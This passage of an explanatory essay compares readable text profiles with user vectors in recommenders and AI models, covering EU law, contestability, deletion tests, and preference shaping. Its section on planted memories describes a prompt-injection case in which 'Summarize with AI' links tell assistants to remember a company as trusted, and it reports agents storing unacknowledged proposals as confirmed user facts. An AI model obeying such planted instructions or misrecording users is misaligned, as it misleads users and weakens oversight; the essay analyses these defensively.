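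Article 40 has the most potential, but it does not mention source code. Bekavac and Mayer think code could be included, and they list what researchers should request for each unresolved question. For instance, they would ask about checkmarks by requesting how sensitive the model's scores are to the author's status and what experiments X has run.

Enforcement has dealt with access more often than with ranking. In October 2025, the Commission made a preliminary finding against TikTok over researchers' access to public data. That December, it fined X €120 million over its checkmark design, advertising archive and restrictions on researchers' access to data. Its 2026 findings against TikTok concerned addictive design in February, minors' accounts in July and rabbit holes in November. The February finding covered the personalized recommender, but officials described the November case as their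 first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations. The November case is still preliminary, so no final decision has established how the Act applies to such a system.

The law's scope is also growing. The Commission has proposed a separate KIDS Act that would stop platforms from relying only on engagement to recommend content to children. Bot Mutiny reports that the Commission has also designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. It is unclear how rules written for recommender systems would apply to a personalized chat answer.

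### Whether "main parameters" can describe a learned ranker

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a platform to disclose the most significant criteria its recommender uses and the reasons for their relative importance. X could have done this in one sentence for its 2023 checkmark boost. A platform with a learned ranker could truthfully list likes, viewing time and followed accounts, but two users with different feeds would read the same list, and neither could learn from it how the model turns their history into recommendations.

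X now publishes the weights it gives to predicted actions, which makes the list more informative. The list still doesn't show how the network predicts those actions from a user's history, and publishing the network's millions of parameters wouldn't help a reader understand that.

A platform could instead report the measured effect of each input. For example, it could say that ignoring viewing time would replace six of the first ten videos in the average user's feed, while ignoring "not interested" taps would replace one. Users could understand this, and an auditor who could run the model could check it. The statement would also remain true if the system stored its vectors in a rotated form. The platform would also need to report how much the effect varies between users, because an average of one replaced video could mean a small change for everyone, or ten different videos for one user in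 ten and no change for the others.

This kind of disclosure would give sock-puppet auditors a specific claim to test. TikTok could accurately list both viewing time and "not interested" taps as parameters, but the Commission's objection is about which one prevails when they conflict. An auditor can create that conflict by having an account watch a video to the end and then tap "not interested".

Omitted parameters are harder to find because outside testers can vary only the factors they think of. X's 2025 code referred to an internal table of "evergreen" posts that qualified for extra routes into people's recommendations. The routes into the main feed were switched off by default, and the code didn't show how X chose the posts. Bekavac and Mayer argue that this selection would plausibly count as a main parameter under Article 27 if the routes were active. They knew to ask about it because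 the table's name appeared in the code.

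## Can people correct and contest what the system believes about them?

The audits of X and TikTok examined how a system treats many people at once. A user often has a narrower complaint, that the system is wrong about them. Suppose Ana's assistant has stored the line "Ana enjoys jokes". She has to see the line before she can object to it. If the operator allows it, she can edit the line herself. If she can't, or if her edit has no effect, she can appeal by asking someone with authority over the system to review it. If she is right, the remedy is a corrected record and answers that match it. A product may let her see the line without giving her a way to edit it, appeal or get a remedy.

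People seem to find a standard more helpful when they can question it as well as read it. *iRULER* (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that scores writing against a rubric. Users could ask why a passage got its score and what would raise it, and could get help writing their own rubrics. In experiments with 48 and 36 people, participants found the tool more helpful and controllable than simpler versions, including a read-only rubric. This is only indirect evidence, because the rubrics were used to score people's writing, not to describe their preferences.

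### How much evidence a challenge needs

Two philosophical accounts from 2026 distinguish contestation from *recourse*. In recourse, the decision is treated as correct and the person learns how to get a different one next time, for example by paying off a debt before reapplying for a loan. In contestation, the person argues that the decision was wrong. The accounts differ on how much information the person needs to do this.

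Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, look for evidence strong enough to overturn a decision by the decision maker's own standards. They accept three grounds:

- The system used wrong information about the person, and correcting it would change the decision.
- Equally good models disagree about the person.
- The system overlooked evidence that would change the decision.

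Disagreement among models is a ground for contesting a decision because some of the models must be wrong. Suppose a bank trains ten models in the same way, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point. All ten are about equally accurate, but seven reject an applicant and three approve. Whichever answer is right, at least three models are wrong about this person. If the bank picked one of the ten at random, it had at least a 30% chance of picking a wrong one.

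Freiesleben and colleagues don't think ordinary explanations of a model meet this standard. A counterfactual explanation, for instance, describes a small change that would have reversed the outcome. If a rejected applicant learns that a nearly identical person would have got the loan, and the two should be treated alike, then one of the decisions is wrong, but it could be the other person's approval rather than the applicant's rejection.

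*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) sets a lower standard, under which a decision is contestable if the person has information showing a serious enough possibility of error to trigger a review. A counterfactual can provide this information. An applicant who learns that they would have got an interview if they had been white has grounds to demand a review, even if other changes would also have got them the interview.

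The two papers also make different assumptions about the operator. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that a bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so it should welcome good evidence. Huang and Grote expect conflict, because a company may prefer not to reveal its mistakes and can choose an explanation that hides them. They would let people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with help from a case worker.

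An operator can use both standards, the lower one to decide whether to open a review and the higher one to decide its outcome. Personalization seldom needs the higher one. Ana usually knows better than anyone else whether she likes jokes, whereas nobody knows whether a rejected loan applicant would have repaid the loan. If the operator accepts her word and she is mistaken, she gets some dull answers and can change the record back. The operator has more reason to ask for proof of facts that users may want to misstate, such as their age.

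### Applying both standards to text and vectors

Both papers deal mainly with decisions about loans, jobs and exams, but their grounds carry over to preference records.

| Ground for a challenge | Readable profile | User vector |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong information | Ana points to a false line | Ana points to choices that weren't hers |
| Equally good models disagree | The reviewer gives the same text to comparable executors | The reviewer retrains the model and compares the rankings |
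| Overlooked evidence | Ana adds a line | Ana supplies new choices, or explains herself to a reviewer |
| Improper influence | The reviewer removes the line and compares results | The reviewer changes the data behind the vector and compares results |

Text has the clearest advantage when the information is wrong. Ana can see that "Ana enjoys jokes" is false, and saying so should be enough to start a review. With a vector, she can't say that a value of −1.5 is false, so she has to contest the data behind it, and she needs access to that data. Suppose her nephew borrowed her phone and made 12 of the 40 choices used to fit her vector. If she can see her history, she can identify those 12, and the operator can remove them and fit the vector again.

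To overturn a particular recommendation under the higher standard, Ana would also have to show that correcting her record changes the recommendation. This requires rerunning the system whether her record is text or numbers, so even with a readable profile, access to the system is still necessary.

Huang and Grote give a practical reason to start with the record. In their example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its file overstates her debts relative to her income. A counterfactual explanation would reveal the error only if it happened to mention that ratio. Showing her the file and asking whether it is correct would be easier and more reliable, but this works only if she can understand the file.

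### Instagram's list of topics

Instagram offers a readable list of topics on top of a large recommender. Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) announced the feature, called "Your Algorithm", which launched for short videos in the United States in December 2025. By June 2026 it also covered the main feed and the Explore page and was available worldwide in English. Users see an AI-written summary of the topics that influence their recommendations. They can ask for more or less of a topic or add a new one, and a single change applies across the app.

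Instagram says that recommendations will adapt, but it doesn't say in its announcement how many posts change after a typical edit, how long the change lasts, or what happens if someone asks for less of a topic but keeps watching it. The ranking system may also use something other than the summary.

The only clue users get about whether an edit worked is the label, such as "From Running", that Instagram can put on a post it recommended because of a listed interest. Someone who removes running can count these labels before and after. The count could mislead, because running videos might keep arriving without the label if the system chose them for another reason. The edit tests described earlier would show whether the edit changed the recommendations, preferably using paired accounts with the same history, only one of which changes its list.

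Changing topics is also different from choosing whether to be profiled. On 5 May 2026 the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, began investigating Facebook and Instagram under the Digital Services Act. It is examining whether users can easily select and change their type of recommender, and whether manipulative design discourages them from choosing one that doesn't use profiling. In July their owner, Meta, sought a court order to halt the inquiries, according to The Irish Times' *Facebook parent Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations* (2026). The outcome could affect how much effort companies may require from users who want to opt out of profiling.

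### What ChatGPT remembers

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 80 regular ChatGPT users, who had requested it from OpenAI under EU law and donated it to the researchers. The data included 2,050 memories from 65 of the users, while the other 15 had none.

ChatGPT created 96% of the memories without a detected request from the user. The researchers detected requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some phrased differently. Even so, most of these users would have had to check their memory page regularly to know what was on it.

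The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the memories and found personal data, as EU law defines it, in 28% of them and psychological information in 52%. The psychological entries mostly recorded desires, such as wanting to make life changes, but some recorded emotions or beliefs. The 28% figure is less reliable, because human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels 74% of the time for personal data and 93% for psychological information.

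Dash and colleagues also describe 84% of the memories as directly grounded in the user's context. This figure comes from word overlap, the share of a memory's words that also appear in the user's history. That history includes earlier memories, so a mistake in one memory could make a later one look well supported. The overlap was 47% when they compared memories with only the messages that triggered them.

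A separate check is more useful for identifying memories that users might contest. GPT-4o judged that users had stated 77% of the memories directly or in other words, and that another 14% followed logically from the conversation. It found weak or no support for the remaining 9% (about 185 memories), although some of these came from uploaded files that GPT-4o couldn't see. In one case, a user asked for bands like Nirvana and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That is a reasonable guess, but the user may have wanted the recommendations for someone else.

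The exported data linked each memory to the message that triggered it. A user appealing a memory can use that message to show that the system misread a particular request. If a memory page listed only the conclusions, the user would have to guess where they came from.

### Making a correction last

If an operator rewrites a user's profile from an unchanged history, a line the user deleted may reappear. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with Tempo, a system that infers people's long-term goals from screenshots of their computer use. Tempo shows the goals in an editable hierarchy, along with the activities it inferred them from, and treats each correction as a constraint on later inferences.

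In one of their examples, someone compares housing costs and looks up schools in another city. Tempo might infer that they want to live somewhere cheaper, and the person might correct this to building a stable home for a growing family. Both goals fit the same behaviour, so the correction gives the system information that it might never get from more screenshots.

Fourteen people used Tempo for a week and rated the accuracy of its goals at 1.25 on average, on a scale from −3 to +3. They also felt they had more agency than with simpler methods. A longer trial is needed to show whether their corrections persist through months of new observations.

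### Whether deletion works

Deletion is the simplest remedy for a user to request, but one of the hardest to verify. Jarin and colleagues, whose invented personas appeared in the first section, tested deletion on five assistants. They first recorded which of the 83 personal attributes each assistant had stored after ordinary conversations. ChatGPT had stored 91% of the health attributes and all the financial ones. Claude had stored the least overall, but this still included every financial attribute.

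The researchers then deleted the chat history and all saved memories, waited 48 hours, and asked about each attribute again. One column of the table gives the percentage of attributes that were stored, meaning that at least one of the researchers' ordinary checks revealed them. The other columns give the percentage of direct questions that the assistant answered with the right detail.

| Assistant | Attributes stored | Correct answers with saved memory kept | Correct answers after full deletion |
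|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 80.7 | 35.0 | 26.7 |
| Replika | 59.0 | about 26 | 13.4 |
| Copilot | 39.8 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Gemini | 33.7 | 10.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude | 31.3 | 10.1 | 0.6 |

Deletion worked almost completely on Gemini and Claude. ChatGPT still revealed details, including a bowel disease and drug use. Copilot's result may be unstable, since in another round, where the personas had pasted in documents, only 1.9% of its answers were correct after deletion.

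The researchers gave the personas unusual details that assistants would be unlikely to guess, though attributes with few possible values, such as relationship status, are easier to guess. The companies acknowledge that deletion can take time to spread through their systems, so some of these details might have disappeared later. The test can't distinguish slow deletion from a copy the company meant to keep, but users could not safely assume that the details were gone within those two days.

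The operator can delete Ana's vector by erasing its two numbers, but her past choices may also have helped train the features that everyone shares. Jarin and colleagues quote a warning in draft guidance from the UK's data-protection regulator that erasing data from a generative model may require retraining or deleting the model.

### Which recommendations a user can reach

Someone whom the system represents as a vector has no readable entry to edit, so they may have to change what they watch or rate instead. In *Recommendations and User Agency*, Dean, Rich and Recht (2019) analyzed how much users can change their recommendations this way. They call an item *reachable* for a user if some allowed change to that person's ratings would make the system recommend it.

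In the earlier example, Ben's vector was (2, 1), film A was at (1, 0), and film B was at (0, 1). Suppose the catalogue also has film C at (0.5, 0.5), and the system recommends one film at a time.

| Ben's vector | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | A |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | B |

Film C's score is the average of A's and B's, so C can tie with them but never score higher than both. Until Ben has watched A or B, no change in his ratings can make C the top recommendation, even if he would like it best. C can come first after he has watched A, because the system doesn't repeat films, but in a large catalogue other films may still keep it from the top. In general, an item can come first for someone only if its vector is at a corner of the *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the items' vectors.

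An auditor can check that film C is halfway between the other two without knowing what any coordinate stands for, because rotating or stretching the whole file would not change that.

Ben's own ratings impose another limit. The system that Dean and colleagues analyse keeps the film vectors fixed and calculates a user's vector as

p = (QᵀQ + λI)⁻¹Qᵀr

Here r lists the person's ratings, Q contains the vectors of the films they rated, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a penalty that keeps p short. Suppose λ is 1, ratings run from 0 to 5, and Ben has rated only one film, with the vector (2, 1). The formula gives him the vector (2, 1) × r/6. A rating of 3 makes it (1, 0.5) and a rating of 5 makes it (1.67, 0.83). Film A always scores twice as much as film B, so he can't raise B above A by changing this rating.

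If Ben keeps his rating of 3 and gives a 5 to a second film, whose vector is (0, 1), his own vector becomes (0.18, 2.55) and the system recommends B. Dean and colleagues prove that a user can reach every item that is reachable at all if they can change as many ratings as the vectors have coordinates and none of the rated films' vectors is a combination of the others. The proof allows ratings of any size, so people who can only give ratings from 0 to 5 may have less control.

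The researchers applied these ideas to 10 million ratings of 10,681 films. Their test was conservative, so a film that failed might still have been reachable. When each film had 16 coordinates, only about 60% of films passed for users who had seen fewer than 100 films. With 256 or 512 coordinates, about 99% passed. The films that failed tended to have fewer and lower ratings. However, users with short histories had more control in models with fewer coordinates, because there were fewer coordinates to influence.

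When people could rate only five new films, they had slightly more control if the films were chosen at random than if the model chose five it predicted they would like. A recommender that shows people only films it predicts they will like is therefore slightly harder to correct.

Reachability measures recourse, meaning whether users can change what they are recommended, not whether they can contest what the system believes about them. Ben can get film B by changing his ratings, without anyone having to admit that the system misjudged him. He may have to give a 5 to a film he disliked, which adds a false entry to his record. The exact results also apply only to models that score items with a simple sum, and to one round of recommendations. For other models, an auditor can try many possible histories, which can show that an item is reachable but can't prove that it isn't.

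With a readable profile, Ben could write that he wants to see film C. The ranker might still not recommend the film, because the edit tests found that its response to the text can be weak. An auditor could try many wordings for each film, but failing to find one that works wouldn't prove that none exists.

### What data-protection law adds

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. According to guidance from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, this includes data a company has inferred, such as the results of a personalization process. Ana could therefore ask for her vector as well as her profile. The GDPR also lets her have inaccurate data corrected. She could use this right to correct a line in her profile that wrongly says she has two children, but it is hard to see what correction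 she could request for a value of −1.5 in her vector.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

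By that standard, sending Ana her vector and the scoring formula would not be an adequate explanation. A company could instead tell her that if she hadn't finished three particular videos, the video at the top of her feed would have ranked fortieth. It could calculate this from either a vector or a text profile, so the ruling doesn't require companies to keep readable records.

An explanation of this kind fits Huang and Grote's standard better than the stricter one. It could give Ana a reason to ask for a review, but Freiesleben and colleagues would want more before overturning the result. They suggest the GDPR may already entitle people to learn how much equally good models disagree about them and to test alternative inputs, though this interpretation is not settled law.

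The scope of these rights is a bigger obstacle for users of personalized systems. The GDPR's right to contest and its guaranteed right to an explanation cover only decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects. In a 2023 case about credit scoring, the Court read "decision" broadly, but the order of videos in a feed would not usually have such serious effects. Ana can still ask for her data and have errors corrected, but she may have no legal right to challenge the recommendations.

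### The privacy cost of a readable profile

If Ana can read her profile, so can a partner who picks up her phone or a thief who gets into her account. In the ChatGPT study, 7% of memories contained the kinds of data that EU law protects most strictly, such as health or religion, but 54% of participants had at least one such memory. Instagram also lets people share their list of interests with friends and followers, and someone might do so without noticing that it includes a topic they had watched in private.

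Ana and the people around her would learn much less from a vector. It offers weaker protection against the company, which could search the vectors for sensitive traits, as the Amazon researchers did.

Operators can reduce the risk without making the whole profile unreadable. Jarin and colleagues suggest requiring a password or PIN for the most sensitive memories. Dash and colleagues trained models to reword a request before it reaches the assistant, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about ways to quit. More than 94% of the reworded requests did not link the sensitive detail to the user. But the assistant then can't remember the detail for someone who wants ongoing help.

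Contesting a record can also require people to reveal more about themselves. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan named Yaojun because vegan diets are often low in iron. The pattern doesn't apply to Yaojun, who has thalassemia, a blood disorder that can cause too much iron to build up. To get the prediction changed, he has to disclose the disorder.

The "what if" questions that Huang and Grote recommend can also put other people at risk, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. Operators therefore need to limit the number of questions, but a lower limit makes users less likely to find a question that exposes an error.

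## Which form makes manipulation easier to detect?

Readable text makes tampering easier to find, as long as someone keeps dated copies and records the source of each change. It helps much less with preference shaping, because a text profile and a user vector can both record a new taste without showing where it came from.

### Planted memories

In February 2026, Microsoft described a form of tampering aimed at the written memories of chat assistants. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website, and clicking it opens the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary of the page, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, it may favour that company in later conversations.

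Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies, mostly by examining links in email traffic. The companies were real businesses in 14 industries, including health and finance, and free tools had made the buttons easy to add. Microsoft doesn't report how many of these attempts succeeded, and it notes that the effect varied between assistants and over time. Several previously reported attacks no longer worked on its own assistant, Copilot.

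Suppose Ana clicks one of these buttons on the website of Brightwell, an invented vitamin shop. Her memory page may then include the line "Brightwell is a trusted source for health advice". If she reads it, she can see that it promotes a company and states an opinion she never expressed, and she can delete it.

Microsoft advises users to remove suspicious memories that they don't remember creating. This test is weak because Dash and colleagues found that ChatGPT saves most memories unprompted, so Ana wouldn't remember creating most of the genuine entries either. Checking whether an entry describes her or promotes someone else would be more useful, although a subtler entry, such as "Ana prefers established vitamin brands", could pass that test too.

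She also has to open the page, and a recommendation for Brightwell would give her little reason to. Microsoft says that even users who suspected tampering might not know how to check for it. It advises companies' security teams to search email and chat logs for links that open an assistant with words like "remember" or "trusted source" in the request. Such a search can reveal where a planted memory came from, which the memory page may not show.

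### A dated line or a shifted number

An outsider can't insert a sentence into Ana's vector, but could change it by generating false behaviour in her account, for example with a browser extension that clicks on videos. Suppose this moves her vector from (0.8, −1.5) to (0.6, −1.0). For the two responses in the first section, the predicted probability that she prefers A falls from 73% to 67%. An auditor can measure this effect but can't tell from the numbers whether the extension, a nephew who borrowed her phone, or Ana herself caused it.

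| | Text profile | User vector |
|---|---|---|
| Entry in a dated log | 3 March: added "Brightwell is a trusted source for health advice", from a link in an email | 3 March: (0.8, −1.5) became (0.6, −1.0) |
| What Ana can judge | Whether the line is true and whether she asked for it | Whether the clicks behind the change were hers, if the operator shows them |
| Effect of ordinary use | Adds or rewrites a line from time to time | May move the numbers at every update |
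| What can hide tampering | Vague wording, or a wrong or missing source | Genuine changes in the same update, or retraining that rotates the whole file |

Direct edits to the stored record are easier to detect with the vector, because an auditor can refit it from Ana's choices and compare the result with the stored version. A profile written by a language model can't be checked this exactly, because a second run may word the same history differently. Refitting wouldn't reveal the browser extension, though, because its clicks would be among the choices used for refitting.

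Some recent memory systems keep logs that make changes to the text traceable. *MemoSync* (2026) presents a tool for programmers who work with AI coding agents. The tool keeps a history of each memory. After each task, a separate conversation with the model checks whether the agent followed the memory, whether the memory changed what the agent did, or whether it had no visible effect. The tool labels each finding as coming from this check or from the agent's own account. An auditor could therefore see when an entry changed and whether it seemed to matter, although a language model still judges whether it mattered.

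*Mi-Memory* (2026) describes a personal assistant's memory that keeps the original observations and a record of any changes the system has reversed. Its design assumes a trusted operating environment and leaves the platform to handle abuse, so its evaluation doesn't show how well these records would hold up if someone tried to falsify them.

The source attached to a memory can also be misleading. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two personal agents stored after conversations in which they had made proposals. Of the stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged, the agents recorded 86% to 100% as confirmed information or facts about the user. If Ana's assistant suggested Brightwell and she ignored the suggestion, her memory page might list Brightwell as her choice, even though nobody had tampered with it. An auditor can distinguish this error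 from a planted memory only if the log records whether Ana, the assistant or a web page made the statement, and whether Ana agreed.

The opposite mistake is to treat a genuine memory as planted because its cited source looks inadequate. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) notes that the passages a model cites for a memory may be only part of the history that supports it. An auditor should therefore search the rest of the conversation history before concluding that a memory has no basis.

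Ana usually can't do any of this herself, because memory pages typically show only the current entries, as Ikeda and Ishikawa note.

### Manipulation through other people's ratings

A system that learns from many people can also be manipulated without anyone changing Ana's record. Community Notes looks for agreement between contributors who usually disagree, and a coordinated group could imitate such agreement. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Gaming Consensus*, using X's published data. They found that fewer than 10 added ratings could lift up to 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores over the threshold for public display.

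The simulations covered only the central scoring method. X has other safeguards, and genuine contributors might rate a note down once it became visible. X has since added a check that recalculates each note's score using only ratings that X requested from contributors, and holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. Four of the researchers work on Community Notes.

A note's score looks the same whether the agreement is real or staged, so an auditor has to look at the ratings. A group that reuses accounts leaves a pattern of shared ratings that becomes easier to see with each use. Outsiders can look for this pattern because X publishes the ratings. Selvam and colleagues acknowledge that publishing them also helps attackers, but it made their study possible. Most recommender operators keep the equivalent data private, so only they could find such a group.

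### Why spot checks miss small changes

An auditor can find a change in a text without knowing how much it matters. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* that natural-looking edits to a rubric can pass benchmark checks while reducing accuracy elsewhere by up to 27.9%. So an auditor who sees an edit in the log still has to compare the system's behaviour before and after it.

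A small sample is often not enough for this. Suppose a system's choices match people's own judgements 80% of the time before an edit and 75% afterwards. If the auditor tests each version on a separate random set of cases, the number needed for each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of agreement. Using 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The result is 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025, or about 1,090 cases per version. With 100 cases per version, the auditor would detect the fall about one time in seven.

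| Agreement before and after | Cases needed per version |
|---|---|
| 80% and 50% | About 36 |
| 80% and 60% | About 80 |
| 80% and 75% | About 1,090 |
| 80% and 78.5% | About 11,500 |

The first and last rows can describe the same edit. If health questions make up 5% of all requests and agreement on them falls from 80% to 50%, overall agreement falls by only 1.5 points. An auditor who samples from all requests would need about 11,500 cases per version, but one who tests only health questions would need about 36. An auditor who reads a line about Brightwell would know to test health questions. With a vector, the auditor would have to score a large catalogue with both versions and find the items whose scores changed most. This also works, but it requires access to the scoring function. An edit to a text may still have effects that its wording doesn't suggest, as Ding and colleagues' result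 shows.

Running both versions on the same cases can also reduce the number of cases needed. If the edit turns 6% of cases from right to wrong and 1% from wrong to right, agreement still falls by 5 points, but about 220 cases are enough to detect the drop. This requires the operator to keep the old version working.

Much of that saving disappears if the executor is inconsistent, like the models Clifford and colleagues tested. If 15% of cases went from right to wrong and 10% from wrong to right, partly by chance, the auditor would need about 780 cases to detect the same 5-point fall. A formula that scores responses from a vector gives the same result every time, so it adds no such noise.

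Ana might notice a planted line, but she could not by herself judge the hundreds of cases needed to detect a small change in how the system applies the text. An auditor has to combine many people's judgements to do that.

### When changing a taste pays

A recommender can shape a user's preferences without a false entry or an attacker. Suppose one chooses videos for Ana over ten periods and scores her engagement in each period from 0 to 1. She likes cooking videos, which score 0.6 per period. Poker videos score only 0.4 at first, but after one period she comes to like poker, and they score 0.9 from then on.

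| Strategy | First period | Each later period | Total over ten periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve her existing taste | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Change her taste | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.4 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.5 |

A recommender that maximizes engagement in the next period would choose cookery, while one that maximizes total engagement would choose poker, which already leads by 1.3 to 1.2 after two periods. Nobody has to intend this result. An operator may train the system to increase long-term engagement, and the system may learn that some tastes are easier to satisfy than others.

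Suppose the system updates Ana's profile using her last 20 clicks. Before the change, 19 are on cookery videos and 1 is on a poker video. Afterwards, 5 are on cookery and 15 are on poker. A text profile would change from "enjoys cookery videos" to "mostly enjoys poker videos". If the vector were the average of the videos she clicked, with cookery at (1, 0) and poker at (0, 1), it would change from (0.95, 0.05) to (0.25, 0.75).

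Both records are accurate, but each would have been the same if a friend had taught Ana to play poker and she had made the same 20 clicks. Any method that computes a profile from clicks alone gives the same profile for the same clicks, whether in words or numbers, so the profile can't show what caused her new taste.

A log of what the recommender showed her would provide some evidence. If it had filled her feed with poker videos before she first clicked on one, the system was probably promoting poker before she was interested in it. The log still wouldn't show whether she would have come to like poker anyway. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) describes the same difficulty. When a system keeps learning from its users, it is hard to tell whether it has learned about them, whether they have changed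 by themselves, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score.

### Estimating the change before it happens

To separate the system's influence from other changes, an investigator has to estimate what people would have wanted under a different recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, do this with records of past use:

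1. They collect the lists of items that earlier recommenders showed people and the item each person chose.
2. They train a model on these records to predict a person's next choice. It first estimates the person's current preferences, then uses an assumed rule to turn preferences into choices.
3. They simulate a new recommender. It offers a list, the model predicts a choice, and that choice becomes part of the history for the next step.
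4. They repeat the simulation many times to estimate where people's preferences would end up.

They then compare these preferences with baselines they consider "safe". In one, the person keeps their original preferences. Another is the *natural shift*, the change that would occur if a recommender showed items at random. This is a rough substitute for having no recommender, since real people without one don't choose from random lists.

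The distance from a baseline is the engagement a recommender gets minus the value of the same choices under the baseline preferences. In Ana's case, ten periods of poker produce engagement of 8.5 under her changing taste. Under her original taste, each period would be worth 0.4, or 4.0 in all, so the distance is 4.5. For cookery, the distance is zero. The calculation uses only items' preference scores, so the result is the same whichever of many equivalent sets of numbers represents the preferences.

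To discourage such shifts, Carroll and colleagues train the recommender to maximize the sum of three scores: engagement under current preferences, the value of the same choices under the original preferences, and their value under the naturally shifted preferences. If Ana's taste would not have changed naturally, cookery scores 6.0 + 6.0 + 6.0 = 18.0 and poker scores 8.5 + 4.0 + 4.0 = 16.5, so the recommender chooses cookery. With only one of the two baselines (original or naturally shifted preferences), poker would score higher, 12.5 to 12.0, so the result depends on how much weight the designer gives the baselines.

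The researchers tested this on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. The table gives average totals.

| How the choices score | Considers only the next step | Considers the long term | Long term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Under original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under naturally shifted preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

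The unpenalized long-term recommender got the most engagement, but its choices had slightly negative value by users' original standards. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by about 30%, which an operator might not accept voluntarily. The recommender that considered only the next step also shifted preferences, though less, so short-term training doesn't rule out preference shaping.

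Those figures rely on knowing exactly how the simulated users' preferences change. When Carroll and colleagues instead used only a model learned from past records, it still ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one. But it estimated a combined score of 7.17 for an unpenalized recommender trained in simulation, when the true score was 3.36. An auditor using this method could therefore trust its ranking of recommenders more than its estimates of their scores.

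It is also uncertain how well the method would work on real people. The researchers designed the simulation so that changing preferences would be advantageous, and they had to assume how preferences lead to choices. With real users, an auditor can check predicted choices but can't observe the preferences behind them. Even with a readable profile, the method needs records of what people saw and chose.

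### Changes that people welcome

If the recommender had introduced Ana to chess instead of poker, with the same engagement in every period, the penalty would be the same, but she might be delighted. Ashton and Franklin object to Carroll and colleagues' approach because knowing that a recommender caused a change doesn't settle whether the change was wrong. Some people want their tastes to change.

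The two researchers argue that the system needs to know people's *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone with a guilty pleasure might enjoy a film but wish they didn't. One of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A recommender that kept suggesting mushroom-free recipes would match this person's current taste perfectly, but it might keep that taste from changing.

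Carroll and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that their list of safe changes is incomplete, so their method will penalize some harmless recommenders. They also write that they don't want a system that tries to keep people's preferences fixed. Their measure is better for choosing which changes to investigate than for deciding which ones are manipulative.

Readable text has a clear advantage when Ana can write part of the profile herself. She can write "I watch poker videos, but I want to stop" or "I'd like to get into chess". Her clicks alone can't distinguish a guilty pleasure from one she is happy with, so neither a vector fitted to them nor a text profile that a model writes from them can make that distinction. An operator who uses vectors could also ask Ana and store her answers.

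Ashton and Franklin suggest that recommenders tell people what they have inferred and ask whether it is right. If a system infers that someone likes 1970s musicals and the person disagrees, the system can treat the behaviour behind the inference as an anomaly. The system could also ask for consent before showing something likely to change a person's tastes, much as film ratings warn viewers about content.

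Asking doesn't fully solve the problem, because a recommender could change people's meta-preferences too. After months of poker, Ana might say she is glad to have discovered it. Dated statements would help an auditor. If Ana wrote in January that she wanted to avoid gambling and in July that she approved of poker, the auditor would know to investigate the months between, though she could still have changed her mind on her own.

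### How large the effects are

In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) tried to measure preference shaping from outside the company, using about 51 million public Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. The measure, Barrier-to-Exit, is roughly how much rating a person does in a category as their interest in it falls from unusually strong to unusually weak. Barrier-to-Exit rose over the period, which might mean that it became harder for people to change their tastes.

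The data can't show whether Amazon's recommender was responsible, because they include what people rated but not what Amazon recommended or what people bought without rating. The final analysis also covered only 50,626 of about 15 million users, because the measure exists only for active users whose preferences had changed. The book categories had readable names such as "Thriller", but this didn't make up for the missing records.

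Randomized experiments can identify causes. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

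| Treatment | Shift in standard deviations | Shift on a yes/no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

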